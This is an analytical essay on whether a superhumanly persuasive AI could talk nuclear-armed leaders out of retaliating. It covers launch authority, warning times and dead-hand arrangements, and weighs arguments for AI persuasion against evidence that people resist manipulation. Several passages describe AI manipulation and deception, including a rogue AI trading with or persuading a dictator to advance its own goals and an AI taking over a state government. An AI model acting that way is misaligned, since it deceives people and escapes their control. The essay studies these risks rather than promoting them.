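# Whether superhuman persuasion could talk hostile leaders out of nuclear retaliation

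## How the decision to retaliate is made, and what persuading a leader would mean

Nuclear deterrence means discouraging an attack by making the attacker expect nuclear punishment. It centres on the second strike, a nuclear attack in reply by a state that has already suffered one. If each side can survive the other's worst attack and still reply with devastating force, starting a nuclear war amounts to suicide. States therefore go to great lengths to make their weapons hard to destroy. The United States spreads its warheads over underground silos, bombers and submarines. Russia and China also move missiles around on large trucks, and Britain keeps its entire force in submarines.

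Some writers have asked whether advanced AI could let one state get around this arrangement. Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace discussed the question in an interview with 80,000 Hours, which researches careers and global risks. Lalwani listed three ways to undermine a second strike: destroy all of the rival's weapons at once, disable the networks that carry its launch orders, or build missile defences good enough to stop whatever it fires back. An essay called *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* adds a fourth, using AI to talk the other side's leaders out of launching. The victim's submarines would still be at sea and fully armed, but the person entitled to fire their missiles would have decided not to.

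Persuading leaders not to retaliate is at least a coherent idea, because deterrence depends on a decision to retaliate as well as on surviving weapons. A government contemplating a first strike has to guess whether enough of the enemy's weapons would survive and whether anyone would use them. If it were sure that nobody would, the weapons would not deter it, but it would have to be sure before it struck. Winter-Levy points out that one submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, so an attacker hunting submarines has to find every one. An attacker relying on persuasion has a similar problem, because an argument that works nine times in ten still leaves the attacker a one-in-ten chance of losing its own cities.

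### Who can give the order

Under the American rules, which are the best documented, only the president can order the use of nuclear weapons. Military leaders advise and then transmit the order, and neither they nor Congress can overrule it, according to the Congressional Research Service, which briefs US legislators. *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025), a history of launch authority written for the Federation of American Scientists, traces the rule to a 1948 National Security Council paper. The Defense Department reaffirmed the rule in 2024. People who worry about this arrangement mostly worry that a president could start a nuclear war alone, but as far as the published rules go, the same authority also lets a president choose not to retaliate after an attack.

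Russia's published deterrence policy, which Vladimir Putin last revised in November 2024, also reserves the decision for the president. But the defence minister and the chief of the general staff have communications briefcases like the president's, and outside specialists disagree about whether a launch order needs the cooperation of either.

China discloses the least about how it would decide to retaliate. Since its first nuclear test in 1964, it has promised never to use nuclear weapons first, so its declared policy allows their use only in retaliation. Its armed forces answer to the Central Military Commission, which Xi Jinping chairs. Foreign analysts infer that the commission would issue a launch order, probably after a decision by the Communist Party's top leaders, but China has published no account of the procedure comparable to the American ones.

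In Britain the prime minister has authority over nuclear use, and the order would go to whichever missile submarine is on patrol. In North Korea that authority belongs to Kim Jong Un alone, which a law of September 2022 restated, as Davenport (2022) reported in *North Korea Passes Nuclear Law*. Cole (2026), in *North Korea drops new constitution*, reported that Pyongyang had put a revised constitution online that November. It specifically names Kim's command of the nuclear forces, while the earlier text covered only the armed forces in general.

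### How many minutes a leader has

According to the Congressional Research Service, a long-range missile fired from Russia would reach the United States in around 30 minutes, and one fired from a submarine near the coast might take half that. Most of this time goes to detecting and assessing the attack, reaching the president, and carrying out the order. In Knight-Boyle's account, satellites pick up the heat of a launch almost instantly, and warning teams at two military commands assess how confident they are that an attack is coming. Officers then open a conference call and bring in more and more senior people, until someone asks for the president. Ground radars, which give an independent check on the satellites, would see a long-range missile only about ten minutes after launch. Once the president gives an order, the Pentagon's command centre needs roughly a minute to send it out, and the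 crews then have to authenticate it and prepare to fire. The Congressional Research Service notes that some analysts think this leaves the president less than ten minutes to review the information and options and choose.

The ten-minute limit applies only to a president who wants to launch before the enemy's warheads land. The argument for launching that quickly is that missiles in silos and the command system may not survive the attack. But submarines at sea probably would survive, and bombers could take off early, so the president can also wait. The Council on Foreign Relations notes that no rule requires a launch on warning, and that the Biden administration confirmed in 2022 that presidents need not rely on one.

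Comparable public figures for the other four countries are scarce, so these estimates are inferred from distance. Moscow has about the same half hour against missiles fired from American soil, and less against missiles from submarines in nearby seas. London and Pyongyang have even less time because their most likely attackers are closer. Britain has little reason to hurry, since its submarine on patrol does not have to fire before warheads land. Kim has more reason to hurry, because South Korean missiles are only minutes away and South Korea's military openly plans for strikes on the North's leadership.

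### Orders that do not wait for the leader

A leader who has ten minutes to decide whether to retaliate may be dead five minutes later. Nuclear states have prepared for the leader's death in several ways, which matter here because persuading the leader achieves nothing if someone else with the authority to order retaliation has already done so.

The United States gave subordinates advance authority to use nuclear weapons if the leader was dead or out of reach, a practice called predelegation. Knight-Boyle recounts that President Eisenhower began in April 1956 by allowing air defence forces to use nuclear weapons against bombers attacking American territory. Instructions he approved in 1959 let certain commanders answer a major attack with nuclear weapons if they had no time to consult the president or could not reach him. He did this because early warning barely existed and the military had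 no efficient way to get a president's order to the forces. Standing orders codenamed Furtherance, in force from 1957 to 1968, called for an automatic "full nuclear response" against both the Soviet Union and China if the president died or disappeared during an attack on the United States. Officers would still have had to carry out these orders.

Presidents' advisers disliked predelegation. McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, warned in 1961 that a subordinate commander who could not reach the president might start a thermonuclear war on his own initiative. In October 1968 every adviser at a White House meeting urged Lyndon Johnson to revise the Furtherance orders, and he did. The last formal predelegation, which covered low-yield weapons for air defence, appears to have ended in 1992. Declassified papers document the early history well, but historians' conclusion that the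 practice has ended completely rests on a record that is still partly secret.

In Britain, each new prime minister writes by hand to the commanders of the country's four missile submarines, telling them what to do if an attack has destroyed the government and they can find no surviving authority. Officials and former prime ministers have confirmed that these "letters of last resort" exist, but the public doesn't know what any of them contains, because the practice is to destroy them unread when a prime minister leaves office. The options usually reported are to retaliate, to hold fire, to put the submarine under an ally's command, or to leave the choice to the captain. Whether Britain retaliates might therefore depend on a choice the prime minister made years earlier.

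Russia's Perimeter system, which Western writers often call the "Dead Hand", is the best known of these arrangements and the one most often exaggerated. Former Soviet officers and engineers began describing it to Western researchers in the early 1990s. In their account, the leadership would switch it on during a crisis. If sensors then detected nuclear explosions on Soviet soil and the links to the general staff were lost, authority would pass to a small crew in a deep bunker, who could launch rockets that broadcast launch orders to the missile force as they flew. A commander of Russia's missile forces said publicly in 2011 that Perimeter still existed and was on duty. Most of the people who worked on it have said that it could not fire unless the crew acted, but how the present version works is guesswork.

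Davenport reports that North Korea's 2022 law requires a nuclear strike to be launched "automatically and immediately", under a plan decided in advance, if an attack endangers the command system. North Korea has not disclosed how the strike would be launched, so "automatically" could mean anything from a computer to a general with a sealed order of the kind the United States relied on in the 1960s.

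The new constitution has caused some confusion about the automatic strike. Fox News described the strike as part of an updated policy in 2026, but the sentence it quoted is nearly identical to the one in the 2022 law. Article 89 of the constitution, as translated in the Institute for the Study of War's *North Korea's Constitutional Amendments Cement the Regime's Strategic Posture* (2026), says only that Kim "may also delegate" the authority to use nuclear forces to the state's nuclear command organisation. The institute treats this as North Korea's first mention of delegation. *Quick Take* (2026), published by 38 North, a website that specialises in North Korea, judges it highly probable that the article only makes an older practice public. That seems the better reading, since the 2022 law already implied that someone or something other than Kim would act. As the institute says, it remains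 unclear whether Kim would be willing to hand over authority in a real crisis.

The American orders, the British letters and Perimeter (if the officers' account is right) take effect when the leader is dead or out of contact, so a leader who is alive, in contact and determined not to fire can still prevent a launch. The North Korean clause requires only that the command system be "in danger". Read literally, it would let the strike go ahead even if Kim were alive and willing to hold back. Nobody outside the regime knows whether he could stop it.

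States might also adopt more of these arrangements. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, suggest that governments afraid of assassination by AI-guided drones could delegate launch authority, or build systems that fire unless someone cancels the launch at regular intervals. Either measure would also make it less useful to persuade a single leader. Both would raise the risk of accidental war, as Goldstein and Salib stress.

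### What counts as persuasion

Persuasion here means changing what someone believes or chooses through communication. It is easily confused with other ways an attacker could stop a president from launching. The attacker persuades if it convinces the president that firing back would kill millions of people and save none of the president's own. It coerces if it threatens to destroy the remaining cities if the president launches any missiles. It trades if it offers to pay for reconstruction or promises the president a safe exile. If it sinks the submarines, it physically disarms the president, regardless of what the president believes.

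Deception can count as persuasion in the sense used here, as when a president holds fire after believing a persuader's lie that the explosion was an accident. Feeding false data into the warning radars is better classed as sabotage, because it corrupts the evidence before anyone has made a case to the president.

Threats are harder to separate from persuasion, since any message from a nuclear attacker carries an implicit threat. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* puts persuasion under the same heading as "salami-slicing", which means extracting concessions one at a time with superior force in the background. The two may well work together, but the claim examined here is that the AI's skill with words would change the outcome. That skill has added nothing if a president gives in because the enemy's army is overwhelming, and would have given in to a blunt telegram from a human diplomat.

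The word "superhuman" also covers several different abilities. An AI might persuade better than most people, as a good salesperson does. It might persuade more reliably than the best human negotiators and advocates, which is what "superhuman persuasion" means from here on. Or it might be able to make anyone believe or do anything. A chess program that beats every grandmaster still cannot win from a lost position, and an AI that persuades better than any human may still face listeners whom no message would move.

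People who write about AI and deterrence do not always distinguish superhuman persuasion from irresistible persuasion, though *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* does so fairly carefully. It assumes that a generally superhuman AI would be superhuman at persuasion, but expresses doubt that this would be enough to sway leaders on their most vital decisions, especially leaders with AI advisers of their own. Goldstein and Salib consider underrating AI the most common mistake in such debates, and imagining "arbitrarily powerful, even godlike, AIs" the next most common. An irresistible persuader would succeed by definition, so the case worth debating is an AI that persuades better than the best humans but can still fail.

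### When a leader might be persuaded

A persuader could try to prevent the use of nuclear weapons when a leader faces demands before any attack, when an attack seems to be under way, or after a strike has landed. The leader would have to believe something different in each case.

Before any attack, a leader must decide whether to give way to a stronger state that wants, say, territory or the end of a weapons programme. The weaker state can refuse and let the risk of nuclear war grow. Winter-Levy describes such contests as tests of nerve more than of strength, in which the side that cares more can often hold out. To concede, the leader would have to believe that refusing would be worse than giving in, and that the other side would make no further demands. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* imagines the United States using propaganda to convince China's elite that a war over Taiwan was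 unwinnable. The persuader could have months or years to do this. But the essay admits that nobody can predict which demand a leader will fight over, because that depends on domestic politics, fear for the regime and even personal honour.

Once missiles seem to be in the air, the leader has minutes to decide whether to retaliate. Several beliefs would justify holding back. The warning might be false, as it was several times during the Cold War. The attack might be real but small, or enough of the country's own weapons might be safe that it could retaliate later. The last belief would be the easiest to persuade a leader of, and for a US president it is close to official policy. But it would also help the attacker least, because a leader who waits can still fire an hour later.

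Once the warheads have landed, the leader knows the attack is real. To hold back, the leader would have to believe that retaliating would protect none of the survivors and would bring more strikes on them, and that the enemy will stop if nobody fires back. People disagree about whether a leader in that position could accept this argument, but there may be time to make it. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) notes that American command systems have to keep working during and after an attack, so a surviving president might deliberate for hours or days. If the leader has died, the persuader would have to convince someone else, such as a vice-president in an aircraft, a duty crew in a Russian bunker, or a British submarine captain with a letter of instructions from a dead prime minister.

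## The case that a superhuman persuader could succeed

Most people who expect AI to become a superhuman persuader have general reasons for thinking a machine could persuade better than the best humans. Those reasons would have to extend to a leader deciding whether to launch a nuclear retaliation, a case most of these people do not have in mind. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* directly connects superhuman persuasion to that decision.

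### Persuasion as a way round the deterrent

The essay treats persuasion as part of "escalation management", which means keeping the other side from ever deciding to launch. The alternatives look hard. The essay gives low odds to destroying every enemy weapon in one strike, because decoys and camouflage are cheap. It also estimates that the United States would need more than 1,600 interceptors to be sure of stopping a single North Korean Hwasong-18 missile. A strike that missed some weapons and a defence that stopped most of the rest might succeed together, but the attacker would risk losing its cities if either failed.

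Escalation management would go more slowly. Besides propaganda and salami-slicing, the stronger state would use AI to sabotage its rival's factories and military research in ways it could deny. Because a leader's breaking point is hard to guess, the AI would also have to accurately predict or manipulate the leader's reactions. The essay's precedent is the Soviet Union, which collapsed with its nuclear arsenal intact, partly under the economic pressure of the arms race, although the United States never defeated it in war.

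The essay is less certain about how much the persuasion itself would achieve. It expects an AI persuader to be very effective against an ordinary person who has no AI help, reasoning that the algorithms that choose what people see online already shape their preferences without their noticing. This is weak evidence about heads of state, because a recommendation algorithm gets thousands of tries at each user and very little depends on any one of them. If leaders have their own AI advisers, the essay expects the advisers to win, because leaders would trust them more and the advisers would have the advantage of arguing for the truth.

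The essay concludes that a large American lead in AI probably couldn't undermine China's deterrent. China has only about 600 warheads, but its own AI industry could help it protect its leaders from AI persuasion and develop new weapons fast enough to keep an attacker unsure of success. Russia has a huge and varied arsenal but almost no ability to compete in AI. In the essay's scenario, the United States and China cover their interiors with self-replicating factories while Russia's economy becomes irrelevant, until nuclear threats are Moscow's only remaining influence and the state is vulnerable to political collapse. The essay considers the smaller nuclear powers much easier to disempower because they have fewer warheads for a defence to stop and most of them depend more on outsiders, as North Korea depends on China for coal and food.

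These verdicts depend surprisingly little on persuasion, and all three could be right even if no AI ever talked a leader out of firing. The essay predicts that China will resist persuasion, Russia will be outgrown, and the small states will be outgunned or squeezed economically.

The economic part of the argument faces the objection that economic superiority can give little leverage over a nuclear-armed country. The 80,000 Hours interview with Winter-Levy and Lalwani uses Russia as an example. The American economy is already about 15 times the size of Russia's, yet Washington's leverage is limited because Moscow can raise the risk of nuclear war over anything it cares about enough. A summary of the interview, *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won't end nuclear deterrence*, adds that North Korea resists coercion by the United States and South Korea despite a 1,000-fold economic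 disadvantage. A defender of the essay could reply that AI would make the gap with Russia much wider, but that reply is harder to make about North Korea, where the gap is already enormous.

### Whether the best humans are near the limit

The essay assumes without argument that AI would become superhumanly persuasive. Scott Alexander, who worked on AI 2027, a 2025 scenario of very rapid AI progress, gives an argument for that assumption in *My Takeaways From AI 2027* on his blog, Astral Codex Ten.

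Alexander assumes that persuasion is an ordinary human skill. Some people are better at it, probably because they learn more from each social encounter, and a superintelligent AI could learn that way too. He also assumes that the skill follows a bell curve, with Bill Clinton among the few people at the far end for charisma, as Usain Bolt is for sprinting.

If a law of nature capped running speed at 15 miles an hour, many good athletes would reach 15 and none would stand out. Bolt does stand out, which suggests that the human record depends on how many people there are and not on a natural limit. The ultimate limit on speed is the speed of light, which is tens of millions of times faster than Bolt. It would likewise be a strange coincidence if the most persuasive person alive were exactly at the limit of what persuasion can do.

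Statisticians measure distance from the average in standard deviations. If charisma follows a bell curve, about one person in a billion is more than six standard deviations above average. A world of 8 billion people should then contain about eight such people, with the most charismatic at roughly 6.3. The maximum rises very slowly with population, and it would take about 800 billion people to produce someone at 7. Whether charisma follows a bell curve that far out is a guess, since no test can identify the most charming person in a billion. But if it does, the 6.3 figure reflects the number of people alive and gives no reason to think higher levels are impossible. Engineers trying to build a more charismatic machine would not have to wait for such a person to be born.

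A standard deviation measures how rare an ability is, not what it can achieve. To use invented numbers, suppose the best human persuader has one chance in 1,000 of talking a certain leader out of retaliating, and an AI is six standard deviations better than that person, about as far above Clinton as Clinton is above the average. If each standard deviation doubles the odds of success, the AI's chance is about 6 per cent. If each one multiplies the odds by ten, its chance is 99.9 per cent. Alexander's argument fits both figures equally well, but only the second would be useful to a government that has to be sure before it strikes.

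Clinton's skill at persuasion had limits. In July 2000 he spent two weeks at Camp David trying to get Yasser Arafat and Ehud Barak to agree on peace terms, and failed, although both men had chosen to come and neither was an enemy of the United States. They disagreed over Jerusalem, borders and refugees. It isn't obvious that the talks failed for lack of charm, though a more charming president might have got further.

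It may also not be a coincidence if human persuasion is near its ceiling. A reader commenting on *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do*, an online essay about AI and political power, suggests that persuading others has helped people reproduce for a very long time, so evolution might have brought persuasion much closer to its ceiling than mathematics. The commenter is rightly tentative, because evolution also favored speed, and people are still far slower than cars. But cars are faster because they use wheels and an engine, so the comparison supports Alexander only if there is some similarly different mechanism for changing minds.

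Alexander writes that the AI 2027 team ended up "weakly predicting" that superhuman persuasion is possible, and that their scenario would not change much without it. He imagines a skill a step or two (or three) beyond Steve Jobs, on a scale that runs from a popular schoolchild through a very good salesman to Jobs, rather than instant hypnosis. The AIs in the scenario use this skill to build support for their plans to automate industry, and the government they have to persuade already fears falling behind China. Winning over an enemy head of state is much harder.

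### Combining the talents of great persuaders

An AI no more charming than Clinton might still beat every human persuader by combining all their talents. Alexander lists Otto von Bismarck's statecraft, Steve Jobs's power to inspire and Taylor Swift's popularity alongside Clinton's charm, and treats the combination as the least a superintelligence could manage. Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *The Three AI Pills* (2026) that an AI would also think much faster than a person, have far more information, and notice every small reaction in its target, including body language. He adds that if a task needed a human in the room, the AI could recruit one and dictate through an earpiece.

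A common objection is that persuasion depends on context, such as who is speaking and their history with the listener. Mowshowitz replies that context does not decide everything when humans persuade each other, and that a capable AI could engineer a favourable one. This is a good reply when the AI is dealing with a colleague or a customer. But in a nuclear crisis, the persuader's side is threatening the listener's country or has just attacked it. The AI cannot change that, though it might try to conceal whose side it is on.

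In the LessWrong forum's discussion of *The Three AI Pills*, one reader gives a more exact version of the combined-skills argument. Any single cult leader or salesperson fails with most people, but most people are susceptible to someone, so an AI that could do what all of them do would succeed most of the time. If 20 great persuaders could each persuade one listener in ten, and their successes were independent of one another, an AI with all 20 styles would persuade 88 per cent of listeners. But a leader who rejects the first approach because it comes from the enemy will probably reject the other 19 for the same reason. In that case the successes are not independent, and the AI's chance stays close to one in ten however many styles it has.

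Some of the talents on Alexander's list also came more from power than from skill. Bismarck negotiated with the Prussian army behind him, and Jobs ran the company whose staff he inspired. An AI could copy how either man talked without gaining the power that made people listen to him.

*Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* argues that because Lenin, Hitler and Napoleon Bonaparte each took over a large country, a superintelligence could do the same through human proxies. To the objection that these men were lucky, the essay replies that Lenin failed for years until a war gave him his opening, and that an AI could wait just as patiently while backing many proxies at once and concentrating on those that made progress.

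This is a sensible way to seek power, because most failures would do the AI little harm and it would need only one success. But someone trying to prevent retaliation may have only one leader to convince and one chance to do it, and a single failure could be fatal. The historical cases are also mostly of men who won over their own compatriots. Munich in 1938 is an exception, since Hitler got the British and French leaders to hand him part of Czechoslovakia, but he had an army ready to take it.

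### What an AI could offer a dictator

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to applying the argument to a particular ruler. It notes that a rogue AI pursuing its own goals would find persuasion most useful where power is concentrated. In a strict hierarchy, the AI needs to influence only the people at the top, who can then give orders to everyone else. The AI might, for example, get a dictator to further its goals "in exchange for technological or political advantages".

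The decision to use nuclear weapons is one of the most concentrated there is, which helps the affirmative case. Where one person alone can order retaliation, persuading that person might be enough. A railway, by contrast, needs the agreement of many officials, landowners and courts. Mowshowitz discusses whether a superhumanly persuasive AI could get a high-speed line built between San Francisco and Los Angeles in under ten years for less than $50 billion. The AI policy writer Dean Ball thought it could not. Mowshowitz thinks a sufficiently persuasive AI could, but would end up taking over at least the government of California in the process.

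The dictator example mostly describes a trade, though, since the dictator helps the AI "in exchange for" something he wants. If he would have accepted the same offer from a human diplomat, the technology on offer won him over, rather than the AI's skill at persuasion. That skill would matter if it got him to believe a promise that a diplomat could not make believable, or to want something he had not wanted before. Bengio and colleagues do not try to separate these contributions, and their purposes don't require it, since a rogue AI that trades for a dictator's help is as dangerous as one that persuades him to give it.

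Before any attack, a stronger state could offer a leader money, technology or guarantees of safety in return for concessions, and an AI might be very good at working out what he would accept. Once warheads have landed on his cities, the attacker has much less to offer him, and he has little reason to trust its promises. The terms would also be harder to accept than in the original example, where the rogue AI offers to make the dictator stronger, because the nuclear attacker wants the leader to leave his strongest weapons unused.

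People who disagree about superhuman persuasion sometimes mean different things by it. In the discussion of *The Three AI Pills*, one commenter recalls being convinced for a year and a half that the idea made no sense, then accepting it when a friend explained that it included blackmail, bribery and deception. But blackmail is coercion and bribery is trade, so the commenter may not have accepted that an AI could win by argument or charm.

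Bengio and colleagues give reasons to expect an advantage in persuasion itself. They compare a superhuman persuader to an intelligent adult who talks a child into acting against the child's interests. The adult knows more, reasons better, understands the child's psychology and may have fewer scruples. But children are used to relying on adults, and a head of state does not rely on a foreign enemy in that way. A comment titled *What level of capabilities are we talking about here?* suggests that an AI may not need to be especially persuasive if it has earned a decision-maker's trust by being useful and controls much of what that person sees. An enemy's AI would normally start with neither advantage.

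Bengio and colleagues also concede that some people are harder to persuade than others, and that a failed attempt can leak part of the plan. They suggest that an AI could reduce the risk by building trust first, or by gently nudging someone already choosing between two options. A leak would be disastrous for a state preparing a first strike, because an official who reported that a foreign AI had asked him to oppose retaliation would give his government advance warning of the attack.

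### Methods that nobody can foresee

Some writers think it is a mistake to judge the AI by methods that humans can imagine, as all these objections do. Bengio and colleagues note that nobody can predict the exact moves a chess program will use to beat a human, though everyone knows it will win. Go programs found strategies that the best human players had not thought of. An AI might similarly find forms of manipulation quite unlike those people have learned to resist.

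*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) suggests that humans speculating about whether a superintelligence could disarm a nuclear deterrent might be like gorillas pondering how humans could defeat them. The comparison applies to any method, including persuasion. The political scientist James Fearon has argued that countermeasures could keep nuclear forces safe even from a superintelligence, and has asked how anyone can define something that, by hypothesis, nobody can yet conceive of. Rendall and colleagues reply that a threat can be hard to conceive of without being improbable. Viruses were hard to conceive of before modern medicine, and biological warfare turned out to be a real danger.

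Proponents are right that being unable to imagine how a superhuman persuader would succeed doesn't prove it would fail, but it doesn't prove it would succeed either. Their examples also have stronger evidence behind them than their conclusion does. People are sure that a chess program will win because they have watched such programs win countless games under fixed rules. Nobody has a comparable record of AIs talking leaders out of using nuclear weapons. Nobody understood viruses before modern medicine, but everybody could see that people were falling ill.

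If AI systems had an unforeseen method of persuasion, committed opponents would probably start changing their minds on matters important to them, even when they knew who was addressing them, and experts would struggle to explain why. Success against such people would also rise as AI systems became more capable. Evidence against such a method would include success with hardened opponents levelling off while other abilities kept improving, or the AIs' advantage coming entirely from familiar techniques.

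AI systems beat expert human persuaders in text mainly by supplying more information faster, according to Clark (2026) in *Import AI 462*. Commenters on *The Three AI Pills* disagree about whether newer models are more persuasive than older ones. One thinks progress stopped around late 2024 because developers have no scalable way to score persuasiveness and so cannot train for it, while another thinks the longer trend is still clearly upward.

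People who think a superhuman persuader would use methods we can't foresee can always reply that today's systems are too weak to provide any evidence. They may be right, but if results from weaker systems don't count, only an actual attempt could settle the question. Their argument would still give a threatened country reason to take precautions, since a modest chance of disaster is enough to justify them.

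A persuasion method beyond human understanding would be hard for an attacking government to rely on, because its own leaders could not understand it either. According to the summary of Winter-Levy and Lalwani's interview, leaders planning a disarming strike would have to bet on capabilities they could not test in advance. The same is true of leaders planning to talk the enemy out of firing back. They would have to risk their own cities on an AI's assurance that the enemy will hold fire, without being able to check the AI's reasons.

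## The case that people are too hard to fool

The arguments for superhuman persuasion are mostly about the persuader, while sceptics question whether the listener's mind has a weakness that a cleverer speaker could exploit. Hugo Mercier, a cognitive scientist in Paris, is the best-known defender of this sceptical view. He thinks people reject true information much more often than they accept false information. If he is right, an AI trying to talk a president out of retaliating would face a listener who had evolved to resist harmful advice.

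### Why evolution should have produced wary listeners

*How Gullible Are We?* (Mercier, 2017) argues that a reasonably well-adapted species should not be strongly gullible, although thinkers from the ancient Greeks to the Marxists have portrayed people that way. Mercier, building on work by Richard Dawkins and a colleague, explained in an interview with 80,000 Hours that communication lasts only if speakers and listeners both gain from it on average. Speakers who gained nothing would evolve to stay silent, and listeners who kept losing would evolve to stop listening, much as animals living in dark caves lose their sight.

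Even enemies can communicate if the message is hard to fake. Some gazelles jump on the spot in front of a pack of wild dogs. A sick or old gazelle cannot do this, so the dogs can take the jump as evidence that they would probably lose the chase. A mother and her unborn child share many more interests, but they compete over how much of her resources the child takes. The child has no honest way to show what it needs, so both produce huge amounts of hormones that convey no information. An attacking state's promise to stop if nobody fires back seems more like the hormones than the jump, because a state that meant to strike again would promise the same thing.

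Mercier thinks our ancestors began suspicious and became more open to what others told them, whereas many people imagine an arms race in which gullible ancestors slowly became suspicious. Chimpanzees generally ignore a person who points to show them where something is, while humans rely on each other's word for almost everything. Humans could become so open only because they became good at checking. On this view, people who are too tired or distracted to check a message should become harder to persuade, and Mercier says research supports this. He also cites the almost complete failure of brainwashing in the Korean War, when Chinese and North Korean captors starved and beat prisoners, kept them awake and made them read Mao for hours. Mercier recalls two prisoners who went to China as supposed converts. The usual count is 21 Americans, out of several thousand prisoners, and most of them later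 came home.

Sperber, Clément and colleagues, including Mercier, named these defences in *Epistemic Vigilance* (2010). The term means the mental checks by which people test a message against what they know and against the speaker's competence and motives. The paper compares these checks to walking down a crowded street, where pedestrians trust each other not to collide only because they all pay some attention to each other.

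Some psychologists think people believe first and check later. Daniel Gilbert and his colleagues showed volunteers sentences about supposed Hopi words, such as "A Monishna is a star", each followed by a signal that it was true or false. If the experimenters distracted volunteers during the signal, they tended to remember false sentences as true. Sperber and colleagues object that the volunteers had no reason to care what a Monishna was. A later, similar experiment used statements that would matter if they were false, such as "Patrick is a good father", and the automatic belief disappeared. Few messages would matter more to a leader than a plea to hold fire after a nuclear attack, so people's carelessness about trivia is a poor guide to how a leader would treat one.

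### How the checks work

To understand a message, a listener has to suppose for a moment that it is true and see what would follow. This brings related beliefs to mind, and the listener notices any clash with them. Sperber and colleagues describe three responses to a clash. If the speaker seems unreliable, the listener rejects the message, as most people would if a drunk reported a white elephant around the corner. If the speaker is an authority and the old belief is weak, the listener drops the belief, as when someone who guessed that Gil was in his early twenties accepts Gil's word that he is 29. If the listener is confident in both the speaker and the belief, the listener has to stop and think about which to trust less.

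Listeners judge whether a speaker knows the truth (competence) and intends to share it (benevolence). Three-year-olds already prefer informants who have both qualities, and four-year-olds can predict that a dishonest informant will say something false. Adults also consider what the speaker stands to gain at that moment. Mercier gives the example of a poker game in which you would ignore your brother's advice to fold, even though you might trust him with your house keys.

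An enemy's AI might seem extremely competent, but it would have great trouble appearing benevolent, and the leader would be forewarned because a nuclear attacker obviously wants something. The AI would therefore have to rely on argument. People can accept a sound argument from someone they distrust, because it starts from things they already believe and shows what follows. Mercier's favourite example is Kurt Gödel's proof that mathematics could not have the kind of logical foundations that Bertrand Russell and David Hilbert had spent years trying to build. Mercier says they gave up as soon as they read it. The real history was less simple, since Ernst Zermelo, another leading logician, disputed the proof in 1931, but most logicians did come to accept it.

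A leader who is wary of being fooled could still be moved by an AI that argues brilliantly, if he can check the argument himself. He can work out, for example, that retaliation will not bring back the dead, and a good advocate might persuade him to give that more weight. But to believe that the attacker will stop if he holds fire, he would have to trust the attacker or find independent evidence.

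### What elections and propaganda show

Mercier (2020), in *Not Born Yesterday*, argues that almost all attempts at mass persuasion fail, including those by preachers, politicians and advertisers. Some of the best measurements come from field experiments in American elections, in which a campaign typically chooses at random which voters to contact and researchers compare them with the voters it left alone. Kalla and Broockman (2017), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, combined 40 earlier field experiments and added nine of their own, which increased the evidence on personal contact tenfold. The average effect on people's choice of candidate was zero in both the old and the new experiments.

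A few people could have changed their minds without moving the average much. If one voter in 20 had switched after a visit and nobody had switched the other way, the average effect would have been five percentage points, which 49 experiments would almost certainly have detected. But they could have missed smaller groups, or large effects in opposite directions that cancelled out. PoliSciData, a site that summarises political science research, lists two exceptions from the study. Campaigns changed votes when a candidate held unusually unpopular positions and the campaign invested heavily in identifying persuadable voters. They also had an effect when they contacted people long before election day and researchers measured the result immediately, though it tended to fade.

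A brief by Kalla and Broockman (2017) shows that careful targeting can make political canvassing much more effective. Working America, a union-backed canvassing group, ran early experiments to find out which voters responded, then concentrated on voters like them. In one state this gained 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations than targeting based on polls, experience and intuition, a large effect for politics. An AI could presumably run such experiments faster. But the canvassers succeeded by finding persuadable people and leaving the others alone, while a state planning a nuclear attack would have to persuade whichever leaders the other country has.

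Hitler's speeches seem to have won him few votes, even though Nazi propaganda is a case where strong effects would be expected. *Examining a Most Likely Case for Strong Campaign Effects* (Selb and Munzert, 2018) estimates how his speeches from 1927 to 1933 changed the vote in five parliamentary elections and one presidential election. The Forward reported that the effect was negligible except in the presidential runoff of 1932, when, according to IFLScience, the speeches gained Hitler one or two percentage points in the areas where he held rallies. The runoff campaign lasted only a month, and his 84-year-old opponent, Paul von Hindenburg, made no public appearances but still won by about 53 per cent to 37. Local comparisons like these could miss an effect that newspapers spread across the whole country, but they give little support to the idea that audiences could not resist Hitler's speeches.

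Mercier similarly argues that Nazi propaganda in general built mostly on opinions Germans already held, according to Darwinian Business' review *Not Born Yesterday, by Hugo Mercier* (2022). In the interview he adds that during the war the regime knew Germans no longer believed its propaganda, so it tried to discredit the BBC instead. If persuasion usually depends on existing opinions, an AI would do best with a leader who already had private doubts about retaliating. Some leaders probably have such doubts, but an attacker would struggle to identify them.

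Elections and rallies, however, are a poor model for a long private conversation. Mercier told 80,000 Hours that mass persuasion fails mainly for lack of attention, because few people click on an opinion piece and fewer finish it. He thinks the philosopher Peter Singer would persuade far more people if he could talk to each of his readers and answer their objections. Mercier doubts that AI could persuade many people this way, since people don't have time for such conversations. That is a good reason to expect elections to withstand AI persuasion, but it hardly applies to a persuader with only one target, provided the target will listen. Mercier was also speaking around early 2024, before AI systems had beaten expert human persuaders, and he said he knew little about language models.

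### Cults, frauds and deceived generals

Critics of Mercier point out that people join cults, lose their savings to swindlers and believe ridiculous conspiracy theories. He replies by distinguishing intuitive beliefs, which people act on without thinking, from reflective beliefs, which they may hold just as confidently but which barely affect what they do. An employee who sees the boss shredding documents gets frightened and keeps quiet, but someone who believes that the CIA organised the 9/11 attacks often says so in public and shows no fear that the CIA will come after them. People don't check such beliefs very hard because being wrong has no consequences for them. Mercier thinks most cult members join for company and status, and pick up the doctrine later.

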